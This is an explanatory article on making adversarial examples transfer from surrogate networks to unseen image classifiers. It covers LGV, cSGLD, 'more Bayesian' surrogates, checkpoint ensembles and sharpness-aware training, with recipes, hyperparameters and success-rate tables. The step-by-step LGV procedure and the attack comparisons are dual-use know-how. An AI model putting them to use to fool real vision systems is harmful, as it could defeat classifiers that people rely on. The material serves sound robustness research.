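$$w_0+e_k,\qquad e_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma=0.005.$$

The noise on each weight is tiny, but ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights. With so many weights, the total displacement has almost the same length every time, about $\sigma\sqrt{25{,}557{,}032}\approx 25$. The attacker is in effect sampling from a thin shell around the trained network.

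Adding noise to the surrogate's weights improved transfer to all eight targets, but only within a narrow range of $\sigma$. Success on a separately trained ResNet-50 rose from 45.3% to 60.6%, while success on Inception-v3 rose only from 5.3% to 6.6%. Adding noise to the input gradient instead did not improve transfer at any strength tested.

The method needs no retraining, but the attacker must have training pictures and do some extra computation. ResNet-50 contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using averages recorded during training. Changing the weights makes these averages out of date, so Gubri and colleagues refreshed them by running 10% of the training pictures through each noisy copy. For 50 copies, this amounts to five forward passes over the whole training set.

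### cSGLD

Uniform noise perturbs the weights equally in every direction, although some changes ruin a network and others hardly affect it. Gubri and colleagues (2020) aim to sample from the posterior distribution, which gives weights that training could plausibly have produced. They use cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD), an existing sampler that changes ordinary training in two ways.

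The sampler adds noise to the weight updates. In its standard form, a Langevin update is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla U(w)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and $U$ is the loss over the whole training set plus a penalty on large weights. The gradient pulls the weights towards a low loss and the noise pushes them around. If $\eta$ is small, the weights visited over a long run approximate draws from the posterior.

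The other change is to the learning rate, which rises and falls in cycles. Each cycle starts with a high rate, which moves the weights out of their current region. As the rate falls, they settle in a new region. The sampler adds noise and saves weights only once they have settled. This produces a few samples from each of several regions.

On ImageNet, each cycle lasts 45 epochs (passes over the training set) and yields three sets of weights. The largest run had five cycles, so it produced 15 sets in 225 epochs. That is about 1.7 times the 130 epochs needed to train one ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the noise increases computation by only 0.015%.

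Gubri and colleagues measured how many independently trained networks an attacker would need to match the sampler when the target is also a ResNet-50. Multi-step attacks on ImageNet needed 4.3 to 5.0 networks. Training even the lowest number, 4.34, takes $4.34\times130\approx564$ epochs, or 2.5 times the sampler's 225.

The attack then uses one saved set of weights per step. If the target's architecture is unknown, the attacker can run one sampler for each of several candidate architectures and average one gradient from each. In one test, four architectures served as surrogates and a fifth as the target, with 135 training epochs per architecture. Compared with using one ordinary network per architecture, the sampler raised the success rate from 69.7% to 92.2% when the target was ResNet-50 and from 49.7% to 79.4% when it was EfficientNet-B0. Both methods used four gradient evaluations per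 attack step.

Sampling weights from several regions seems to matter most on large datasets. On CIFAR-10, attack success rose both when the sampler moved to a new region and as it collected more weights within one. On ImageNet, most of the improvement came from new regions, and two methods that sampled around a single trained solution did clearly worse.

### LGV step by step

LGV stays much closer to where it starts. Its learning rate is just high enough to shake the weights out of the place where training left them. Gubri and colleagues proceed as follows with ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

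1. Start from an ordinary network, trained for 130 epochs. Its learning rate began at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs, so training ended with a rate of 0.00001.
2. Set the learning rate to 0.05 and keep it there. This is half the original starting rate and 5,000 times the final one.
3. Train for another 5 to 10 epochs on the same data, with the usual loss.
4. Save the weights four times per epoch. Ten epochs give $10\times4=40$ sets.
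5. Shuffle the 40 sets and attack one of them at each step, starting again from the first when the list runs out.

The attack is I-FGSM with a different network at each step. With 50 steps and 40 sets, it uses 30 sets once and 10 sets twice. Each step runs one forward and one backward pass through one ResNet-50, so the attack takes 50 gradient evaluations, the same as an attack on a single network. Averaging all 40 networks at every step would take $50\times40=2{,}000$.

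The attacker does the extra training only once, before the attack, however many pictures they attack afterwards. Ten epochs on top of 130 add 7.7% to the training computation, and five achieve nearly the same success on most targets. Storage also increases, from about 102 megabytes for one ResNet-50 to about 4.1 gigabytes for 40, at four bytes per weight. Saving two sets of weights per epoch instead of four halves the storage with little loss of success.

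An attacker with limited memory can average the 40 weight sets $w_1,\dots,w_{40}$ into one, $w_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{40}\sum_k w_k$, and attack only that. If the input gradient changed linearly with the weights, the deviations $w_k-w_{\text{avg}}$ would cancel, and the gradient at $w_{\text{avg}}$ would equal the average of the 40 gradients. In practice, attacking $w_{\text{avg}}$ recovers only part of the gain. The table compares this attack with the methods described so far. All use a ResNet-50 surrogate, a budget of 4/255, 50 steps without momentum and one gradient evaluation per step. Rates are in percent.

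| Surrogate | Another ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Gaussian noise on the weights | 60.6 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| Ghost networks | 63.9 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Skip Gradient Method | 64.4 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 10.7 |
| Average of the 40 LGV sets | 84.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| The 40 LGV sets in turn | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

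LGV makes the surrogate a worse classifier. The training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1 in the first extra epochs, and the 40 saved networks together label 70.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original. Individually, the saved networks are usually worse surrogates than the original too. As with ghost networks, the benefit to the attack comes from using the networks together.

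The learning rate matters more than any other setting. Rates between 0.01 and 0.1 reliably improve transfer. At a rate of 1, training becomes chaotic and success on the other ResNet-50 falls from 95% to 9%. At very low rates the weights barely move, so the saved networks probably remain too similar to the original. The best rate also depends on the target. Gubri and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, but 0.1 would have worked better against the Inception networks.

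### The "more Bayesian" surrogate

*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) again adds Gaussian noise to the weights, but first trains the network to tolerate it. Benchmark papers call the method MBA, for "more Bayesian attack". At each step, the attacker draws new weights from a Gaussian distribution around a central set $\hat w$.

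The trouble with noise on a ready-made network is that some draws are poor classifiers. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune $\hat w$ so that the networks around it also have a low loss. Ideally, they would minimise the average loss over all the noise, but this would take many noisy copies at every training update. They instead minimise the loss at the worst weights within the likely region of the noise:

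$$\min_{\hat w}\ \max_{\Delta w}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_{\hat w+\Delta w}(x_i),y_i\big).$$

If even the worst nearby network classifies well, the others should too. For small changes, the loss rises fastest along its own gradient, so the worst change has a simple formula. With $g(w)$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights,

$$\Delta w^*=\lambda\,\frac{g(\hat w)}{\lVert g(\hat w)\rVert_2},$$

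where $\lambda$ depends on the width of the noise and the size of the region. The update then needs to know how the gradient changes along $\Delta w^*$. Computing this exactly would require second derivatives, so Li and colleagues estimate it from a second gradient a small distance $\gamma$ away:

$$g(\hat w)+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(g(\hat w+\gamma\,\Delta w^*)-g(\hat w)\Big).$$

Each update therefore takes two gradient computations, so the method uses about twice as much compute as ordinary training on the same pictures. The attacker also needs labelled pictures for the target's task.

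A further refinement replaces noise of equal strength in all directions with noise shaped by training. The attacker records the weights during training and fits a Gaussian to them, a technique called SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian). The Gaussian is centred on the average of the recorded weights, and its covariance estimates how much the weights vary and which of them vary together.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 separates the contributions. It used I-FGSM with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the average success rate on six other networks.

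| Surrogate | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network | 43.1 |
| Noise on the original weights | 57.4 |
| Noise after fine-tuning | 79.0 |
| Noise shaped by SWAG, after fine-tuning | 83.4 |

Noise alone adds 14 points, fine-tuning the network to prepare it for the noise adds another 22, and SWAG adds 4 more, so most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also works as intended on clean pictures, where it raised the lowest accuracy among 100 noisy networks from 90.6% to 91.9%.

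On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8/255, MBA raised the success rate from LGV's 89.0% to 97.8% on VGG-19 and from 45.8% to 73.1% on Inception-v3. LGV uses one gradient evaluation per step, while MBA uses more when it averages several draws, so comparing success rates alone ignores the extra computation.

### Checkpoints from one training run

Training a surrogate from scratch produces many intermediate sets of weights, called checkpoints, which attackers normally discard. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) keep these checkpoints and attack a selection of them together. They argue that early in training, a network mostly learns patterns that any network for the task would learn. Later, in their account, it also picks up details specific to its training images and architecture,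 and attacks that exploit those details transfer poorly.

To select checkpoints, they use the gap between accuracy on the training pictures and accuracy on held-out validation pictures, which grows as a network overfits. The weight of checkpoint $t$ is

$$p_t=\frac{e^{-k\,\mathrm{gap}_t}}{\sum_s e^{-k\,\mathrm{gap}_s}},\qquad k=1.$$

The attacker discards checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value, then adds the remaining ones from highest weight to lowest as long as their total weight stays within 98%. For example, three checkpoints with gaps of 2, 3 and 5 percentage points have weights of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The first two add up to 96.5%, and the third would push the total over 98%, so the attacker uses only the first two.

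In the ImageNet experiments, the rule kept about 40 checkpoints from a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. Adding the most overfitted checkpoints lowered the attack success rate. Against four convolutional networks, the success rate was 89.1% with the rule and 80.8% with checkpoints chosen uniformly at random.

The standard version of this attack averages the gradients of all selected checkpoints at every step, so ten steps take about 400 gradient evaluations. A cheaper version draws four checkpoints at random for each step and takes 40. Li and colleagues ran LGV in both ways for comparison, also with ResNet-18, ten steps and a budget of 16/255:

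| Method | Networks per step | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 40 | 85.2 | 29.1 |
| Checkpoints | 40 | 89.1 | 33.3 |
| LGV | 4 | 76.7 | 22.4 |
| Checkpoints | 4 | 82.1 | 26.8 |

The checkpoints lead by 4 to 6 points when the attacks use equal computation. But the LGV figures are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues also report that LGV with 40 networks per step did only 3.3 points better than the original LGV, which uses one. In the table, LGV drops 7 to 8 points when it goes from 40 networks to four, so one network per step would have beaten four. Different numbers of attack steps might explain this, but the discrepancy makes small leads in this comparison less certain.

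The surrogate's architecture still limits transfer. Adversarial examples made with ResNet-18 checkpoints fool transformers far less often than they fool convolutional networks. When the attacker also trained a small vision transformer and attacked checkpoints from both runs, the average success rate on transformers rose from 33.3% to 61.8%.

The method needs a complete training history, but public model collections usually offer only the final weights. An attacker who starts from a downloaded network would have to train for 100 new epochs, compared with 5 to 10 for LGV. An attacker who has to train a surrogate anyway needs only extra storage for the checkpoints.

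The surrogate's training set can be smaller than the target's and different from it. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on 5,000 pictures had an average success rate of 98.4% against networks trained on the other 45,000. A surrogate trained on pictures from a different source reached 98.2%. On ImageNet, which is more demanding, a surrogate trained on half of the training set still averaged 58.9% across all eight targets, compared with 61.2% for the full set.

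### Retraining or tuning the surrogate for transfer

Other methods aim for a single surrogate whose gradient transfers well, so the attack needs no collection of weights.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed distribution-relevant fine-tuning in *Toward Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability From a Distribution Perspective*. They reason that moving a picture away from what real pictures of its class look like should fool many classifiers, whatever their architecture. An ordinary classifier's gradient may not point that way, because training optimizes for correct labels and doesn't directly constrain gradients. They therefore fine-tune the surrogate so that the gradient of its log-probability for the correct class matches the direction in which real pictures of that class become more common. Raising the loss then moves the picture towards ones that are unlikely for that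 class.

The true distribution of images is unknown, but a statistical technique called score matching can train the surrogate towards the distribution's gradient using only examples. The attacker needs a labelled training set, and each update takes more computation than in ordinary training because the training objective contains derivatives with respect to the image. The resulting attack, DRA (distribution-relevant attack), still uses one network and one gradient evaluation per step.

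Light adversarial training uses a more familiar objective. The attacker trains the surrogate on adversarial examples with a small budget $\rho$:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le\rho}L\big(f_w(x+d),y\big)\Big].$$

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found that slightly robust surrogates, which are adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget, make targeted attacks transfer much better, even from convolutional networks to transformers. The budget has to be small because a surrogate trained against strong attacks relies on different features from a standard target, so its adversarial examples transfer to that target less well.

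Adversarial training needs the full labelled training set and a lot of computation, because every update includes a small attack on the current batch of images. If that attack takes three steps, each update needs three gradient evaluations to make the examples and one more to adjust the weights, about four times the computation of ordinary training. The attacker can avoid this by downloading a robust network, if someone has published one with a suitable perturbation budget.

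Adversarial Weight Tuning, which Chen, Feng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, needs no training data. The attacker starts from a ready-made network and adjusts its weights during the attack, using the adversarial examples that the attack produces. The adjustments are meant to make the surrogate's loss smoother and to lead the attack to a broad maximum instead of a narrow one. The method requires no preparation, but the weight updates need gradient computations in addition to those that change the picture. LGV does its extra training once, whereas Adversarial Weight Tuning repeats its weight updates for every new batch of pictures. The method falls between test-time techniques and retraining, since the attacker changes the weights by gradient descent, but only while computing the example.

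## Why do neighbouring weights make a better surrogate?

The weights that LGV collects during its extra training epochs lie near one solution, while the target's weights come from a separate training run and lie elsewhere, so it is not obvious why exploring the surrogate's neighbourhood should help against the target. In the LGV paper, Gubri and colleagues point to two properties of the saved weights. They lie in a flat region, where small changes to them barely affect the loss, and they differ from one another in directions that matter for transfer.

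### The misalignment hypothesis

The first part of the explanation comes from research on why networks work on new pictures. If the loss on test pictures is a slightly shifted version of the loss on training pictures, weights in a wide valley keep a low loss after the shift, while weights in a narrow valley may not. Gubri and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens between surrogate and target, except that the loss varies with the picture instead of the weights, and the attacker looks for peaks instead of valleys. If the target's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, an adversarial example keeps its high loss on the target only if it is on a broad peak.

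Suppose the attacker can change a picture only along one line, by an amount $d$ between −10 and 10. The surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 10 at $d=4$, which falls by 5 per unit of distance, and a broad peak of height 6 at $d=-5$, which falls by 1 per unit. An attack that looks for the highest loss chooses the narrow peak. If the target's loss is the same curve shifted by $s$, the two examples have these losses on the target:

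$$\text{narrow: } 10-5s,\qquad \text{broad: } 6-s.$$

At a shift of 2, the narrow peak's example has a loss of 0 and the broad peak's has a loss of 4. If the target misclassifies an example whenever the loss exceeds 3, both examples succeed at shifts below 1.4, only the broad peak's succeeds between 1.4 and 3, and neither succeeds at larger shifts.

For shifts below 1, the narrow peak gives the higher loss, so flatness helps only if the models are misaligned enough. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) stresses that an attack must keep the maximum high while making it flat. Gubri and colleagues note that the flattest possible surface has no gradient, which would stop the attack. They consider a simple shift most plausible when surrogate and target share an architecture or belong to the same family.

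### How flat are the weights?

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of greatest curvature, and its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, measures total curvature across all directions. Gubri and colleagues computed both on 10,000 training images. They also moved each set of weights a distance of up to 100 in ten random directions and recorded how much the loss on clean images rose.

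| Weights | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Rise in loss at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 558 | 16,258 | 6.67 |
| Single LGV sets | 168 | 4,295 | 1.12 |
| Average of the LGV sets | 30 | 1,837 | 0.40 |

Near a minimum, moving a distance $r$ along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$. Moving 0.1 in the steepest direction therefore raises the loss by about 2.8 for the original network and about 0.15 for the LGV average. In a random direction, the expected curvature is the Hessian's trace divided by the number of weights, 25,557,032. At distance 100, this gives a rise of 0.36 for the average, close to the measured 0.40. For the original network it gives 3.2, which is less than the measured rise.

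The average of the LGV sets is both flatter and a much better surrogate than the original network, but this correlation doesn't show that flatness causes the improvement. The extra training also changes much else about the network. For example, accuracy on clean pictures falls from 76.1% for the original network to 72.2% for the average.

Another measurement weakens the correlation. Gubri and colleagues took surrogates from the straight line between the LGV average and the original weights. Against targets of the ResNet family, the best single surrogate lay between 15% and 54% of the way from the average to the original weights. They see no contradiction, because the loss looks flat there as well, but something other than flatness must determine which of these fairly flat networks transfers best.

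### From flat weights to broad peaks

The hypothesis concerns peaks in the space of pictures, so flat weights help only if they also produce broad peaks there. One reason to expect that they do is that scaling the pixels has the same effect as scaling the first layer's weights, so a network that tolerates small changes to its weights should also tolerate some small changes to its input. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) gives a more general proposition, that the size of the gradient with respect to the picture is positively correlated with its size with respect to the weights.

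Gubri and colleagues took flat slices through the space of pictures to look at the peaks. Each slice contained a clean picture and two adversarial examples of it, one made with LGV and one with the original network. Averaged over 500 pictures, the original network's loss had a sharp peak, while LGV's example lay in a wide region of high loss on the LGV networks. On the same slices, the loss of a separately trained ResNet-50 had contours like those of the LGV networks but shifted. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the shift is visible.

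But a slice shows only two of the 150,528 dimensions, and the attacks determined which two. Averaging the losses of 40 networks also flattens any peak that only one of them has, so the wide region does not by itself show that flat weights cause broad peaks. Comparing single networks avoids this problem. A single LGV network gives flatter adversarial examples than the original network, and the LGV average gives even flatter ones.

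### Why flatness is not enough

The single LGV networks are also the clearest evidence against flatness as the sole explanation. They have flatter weights than the original network and produce flatter adversarial examples, but individually they are generally worse surrogates. Similarly, moving the original weights in any one of the ten random directions and attacking only the displaced network never improved transfer, although adding fresh noise at each attack step does.

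*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, a theoretical analysis of attacks on several models at once, gives a reason why a set of models can be a better surrogate than its members. It splits the transfer error into two parts, which depend on how strong an attack each member supports and how much the members' predictions vary. Strength and variation are hard to maximise together. The models in an LGV set may each support a somewhat weaker attack but differ enough to more than make up for it.

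But some differences help more than others. Gubri and colleagues added new random noise to the LGV average at each attack step. This raised success by 6.9 points on average over eight targets and two kinds of perturbation budget. The actual LGV sets beat this noisy average by another 16.1 points, with gains from 4.3 to 29.2. Both attacks sample around the same flat centre, so the extra gain must come from where the samples lie around it.

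#### Which directions matter

Each of the 40 weight sets $w_k$ differs from their average $w_{\text{avg}}$ by a deviation $w_k-w_{\text{avg}}$. The linear combinations of these deviations form a subspace of the weight space. Because the deviations sum to zero, this subspace has at most 39 dimensions, while the full space has more than 25 million.

Gubri and colleagues first drew random weights inside this subspace. These came within 1.5 points of LGV on average and beat noise in all directions by 14.7 points. Combining the deviations of the 40 weight sets that training visited in new ways therefore works almost as well as using the sets themselves.

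Gubri and colleagues next used principal component analysis to rank the directions in which the 40 sets of weights vary most. They kept only the top directions, projected every set onto them and repeated the attack. Keeping no directions reduces every set to the average, while keeping all of them restores the full LGV surrogate. Against another ResNet-50, the gain in success was almost proportional to the share of the variance kept. Against Inception-v3, each direction added about the same amount, regardless of how much the sets varied along it. The way one ResNet-50's weights vary is evidently more relevant to attacking another ResNet-50 than to attacking a different design.

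#### Moving the deviations to another network

A further test asks whether the useful directions belong to one trained network or to networks of this kind in general. Gubri and colleagues ran LGV a second time from an independently trained ResNet-50, with weights $w'_k$ and average $w'_{\text{avg}}$, and added its deviations to the first average:

$$w_{\text{avg}}+(w'_k-w'_{\text{avg}}).$$

These borrowed deviations beat random noise by 8.6 points on average and fell 7.5 points short of the network's own deviations. So slightly more than half of the 16.1-point advantage that the network's own deviations have over random noise carries over to another solution.

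The borrowed deviations also help around an ordinary network trained without LGV, but only at the right size. At half size, they beat random noise by 10 points on average. Success is 32.8 points lower when they are used at full size, because they then move the network's weights out of the low-loss region. The best strength for random noise is also smaller around the original network, at half its value around the LGV average.

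These tests let us compare the centre with the deviations. The table gives success rates in percent for a budget of 4/255. Each rate is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.4 points.

| Centre | Deviations | Another ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | None | 45.3 | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| Original network | Random noise | 60.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
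| Original network | Borrowed from a second LGV run, at half size | 73.3 | 32.6 | 9.6 |
| LGV average | None | 84.9 | 44.2 | 12.2 |
| LGV average | Random noise | 90.2 | 49.9 | 13.5 |
| LGV average | Borrowed from a second LGV run | 94.3 | 62.2 | 18.7 |
| LGV average | Its own | 95.4 | 69.3 | 25.3 |

Moving the centre from the original network to the LGV average, with random noise around both, adds 30 points on the other ResNet-50 and 27 on DenseNet-201. Replacing the noise around the original network with borrowed deviations adds about 13 and 10. The centre contributes more than the directions, although a good set needs both.

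In these experiments, Gubri and colleagues changed one ingredient and measured the effect on transfer, so the results are causal evidence that both the centre and the directions matter. They don't show that flatness makes the centre good, because the LGV average also differs from the original network in other ways.

### Early stopping

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied flatness in networks that an attacker trains from scratch. Stopping such a network's training early often improves transfer compared with training it fully. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. Transfer to each of ten targets was highest between epochs 51 and 55, although accuracy on clean images kept rising until the end.

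They then trained five networks, each with a single drop in the learning rate, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the drop each time, and there was no peak when the learning rate was constant. This is evidence that the drop causes the peak.

The role of sharpness is less certain. In the standard training run, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace both fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped, then slowly rose as transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues describe training as bouncing across a valley before the drop, then descending and eventually settling in a deep, narrow hole whose features are too specific to that network. But the learning-rate drop changes sharpness and transfer at the same time, so their matching curves show only a correlation.

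They did find evidence against a competing explanation, that networks learn robust features first and brittle ones later. A robust feature still predicts the label after a small adversarial change, while a brittle one does not. Transfer peaked and declined at about the same epochs whether the surrogate was trained on data with mostly robust features or mostly brittle ones. If the order of learning explained why early stopping helps, the surrogate trained on mostly brittle features should have kept improving.

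### Training for flatness

To test flatness more directly, Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each training update, SAM first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$e_t=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert_2},\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t+e_t).$$

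(The formula omits the usual penalty on large weights.) Training with it favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. The "more Bayesian" surrogate uses the same worst-case move during fine-tuning, and this move doubles the number of gradient computations. The usual $\rho$ is 0.05, but attacks transferred better with a much larger value, which the paper gives as 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in another.

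The table shows the average success rate over ten targets, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 4/255. The last column compares the computation for training on ImageNet with that of ordinary training.

| Training of the surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8 | 56.1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 | 0.77 |
| Weights averaged over the last quarter of training | 20.8 | 60.3 | 1 |
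| Light adversarial training | 49.7 | 62.5 | 4 |
| SAM with a large $\rho$ | 48.8 | 85.5 | 2 |
| AGSAM, an adaptive variant, with a large $\rho$ | 53.1 | 85.7 | 2 |

SAM raises success by about 30 points on both datasets. This experiment is closer to a causal test of flatness than anything in the LGV paper, because Gubri and colleagues changed the training objective specifically to penalise sharpness. Two controls make other explanations less likely. A ResNet-18 trained with the large $\rho$ was less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary one (67.9% compared with 69.8%), so better classification cannot explain the gain. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced transfer, which shows that not every strong constraint on the weights helps.

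SAM may still change more than sharpness. Gubri and colleagues leave its side effects to future work and note that researchers still dispute how sharpness relates to accuracy on new images. The row for averaged weights is another reason for caution, because averaging is known to reach flatter weights but added only 3 points on ImageNet. They explain that averaged weights stay in the same valley as ordinary training, while SAM reaches different valleys.

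If LGV works largely by reaching a flatter region, it should help less when the surrogate is already flat. Consistent with this, LGV raised success by 36 points on the ordinary network (from 17.8% to 53.5%) but by only 6 on the SAM network (from 48.8% to 54.7%). Gubri and colleagues call the two methods complementary because combining them gave the highest success. But starting LGV from the SAM network instead of the ordinary one added only 1.2 points, which suggests that the methods mostly have the same effect. Alternatively, LGV's high learning rate may undo much of SAM's effect, so that both starting points lead to similar weights.

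Flatness in image space seems to be partly separate from flatness in weight space. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) does not change the surrogate but looks for an adversarial example whose loss stays high even after the worst nearby change to the image. It added about 8 points on the ordinary network and 7 on the SAM network. If flat weights already provided all the flatness that matters, RAP should have added much less on the SAM network.

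### Deceptive flatness

Whether a peak counts as flat depends on how one measures it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two measures around an adversarial example $x^{adv}$, both within a radius $\xi$. The zeroth-order measure is the largest fall in the surrogate's loss, and the first-order measure is the steepest slope multiplied by the radius:

$$\Psi_0=\max_{x'}\big[L(x^{adv})-L(x')\big],\qquad \Psi_1=\xi\,\max_{x'}\lVert\nabla L(x')\rVert_2.$$

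Low values mean a flat region. RAP uses the first measure, and penalising the gradient norm (PGN), an attack from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), uses the second. According to Zhang and colleagues, both attacks can settle in places that look flat close by but have steep drops just beyond.

The narrow peak in the earlier example becomes such a place if its top is level, so that the loss is 10 within one unit of $d=4$ and falls by 5 per unit beyond that. At a radius of 1, both measures are 0 for the narrow peak and 1 for the broad peak, so the narrow peak is flatter by both measures. At a shift of 3, however, the narrow peak's loss has fallen to 0, while the broad peak's is still 3.

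Zhang and colleagues propose combining the two measures, but it is doubtful that this removes the problem. A loss cannot fall by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope. If distance is measured consistently, $\Psi_0$ can therefore never exceed $\Psi_1$, so a region with a low $\Psi_1$ also has a low $\Psi_0$. The deception must then come from a radius that is too small, or from an attack that checks only a few points within it.

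Their attack does transfer better. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, its average success rate against six other standard networks is 91.9%, compared with 87.0% for PGN and 79.0% for RAP. But the final version also adds the plain gradients at three neighbouring points, which greatly improved its results. This version computes four gradients at each of 20 samples per step, or 800 over ten steps. The result is good evidence for using information from the neighbourhood, but weaker evidence for this account of flatness. It also concerns only the picture, so it does not test whether LGV's weights are deceptively flat. The loss measurements at distance 100 reach well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of those weights, though only in random directions.

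Theory also limits what flatness can explain. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper limit on how much an adversarial example's loss can differ between surrogate and target. The limit has three parts, which depend on how differently the two models treat the clean picture, on the slope at the adversarial example, and on the curvature there. Flatness reduces only the last two, and a small slope does not guarantee low curvature. In the function $y=\sin(x^2)$, which Fan and colleagues plot, the slope is zero at the top of every peak, but the curvature is about 6 at the first peak to the right of zero and about 31 at the next. They conclude that a flatter adversarial example need not transfer better.

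*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar bound for sets of surrogates, with one penalty for sharpness and another for the mismatch between the surrogates and the possible targets. A flat peak therefore gives little assurance if the surrogates are unlike the target. This fits LGV's results across architectures. All 40 of its networks are ResNet-50s, and its adversarial examples transfer far better to another ResNet-50 than to Inception-v3.

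## Which adds more on the same surrogate, and do the gains add up?

The most direct comparison is in the 2022 LGV paper. Gubri and colleagues ran LGV and four rival techniques on the same trained networks, with the same perturbation budget and number of gradient evaluations. Only DI transforms the input image, although the paper calls the rivals "four established test-time transformations". Momentum changes the optimiser, and ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method change the surrogate. The paper therefore compares LGV, a weight-space method, with only one input transformation, DI in its original form with one copy of the image per step.

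### The 2022 comparison

Every surrogate was a ResNet-50, and LGV's extra training started from the same network that the competing methods used. In each of three runs, Gubri and colleagues used a different trained network and a new set of 2,000 ImageNet test images that all eight targets labelled correctly. The attacks took 50 steps of 0.4/255 within a perturbation budget of 4/255, a quarter of the usual size.

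Four of the targets belong to the ResNet family: another ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-152, and the variants ResNeXt-50 and WideResNet-50. The other four have different designs. The success rates in percent were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ResNeXt-50 | WideResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v1 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.3 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 10.4 | 5.3 |
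| Momentum | 53.0 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 38.1 | 22.0 | 21.1 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
| Ghost networks | 63.9 | 43.8 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 14.6 | 6.8 |
| Ghost networks, momentum | 68.4 | 49.3 | 47.9 | 52.1 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| Skip Gradient | 64.4 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 22.5 | 10.7 |
| Skip Gradient, momentum | 66.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 |
| DI | 75.0 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
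| DI, momentum | 81.2 | 63.8 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 33.0 | 19.4 |
| DI, Skip Gradient | 76.8 | 62.3 | 63.6 | 65.3 | 45.5 | 49.9 | 36.0 | 19.2 |
| DI, Skip Gradient, momentum | 80.9 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 42.1 | 23.6 |
| LGV | 95.4 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 82.1 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 58.1 | 25.3 |

Averaged over the eight targets, the plain attack succeeds 23.1% of the time, DI 47.1% and LGV 70.9%. LGV adds about 48 points, twice DI's 24. It beats DI on every target, by 10 points on Inception-v3 and by 20 to 30 on the others.

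Changing the weights doesn't always work better than changing the picture. Among the techniques that need no training, DI is the best single technique on all eight targets. Ghost networks average 33.6%, and random noise on the weights, which Gubri and colleagues tested in the same setting, averages 31.4%. An attacker with a downloaded network and no training data gains more from DI than from either.

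Most of LGV's lead over DI comes from attacking the collected networks in turn. A single network made by averaging the 40 weight sets from LGV's extra training has a mean success rate of 50.3%, only 3 points above DI's, and does slightly worse than DI on WideResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

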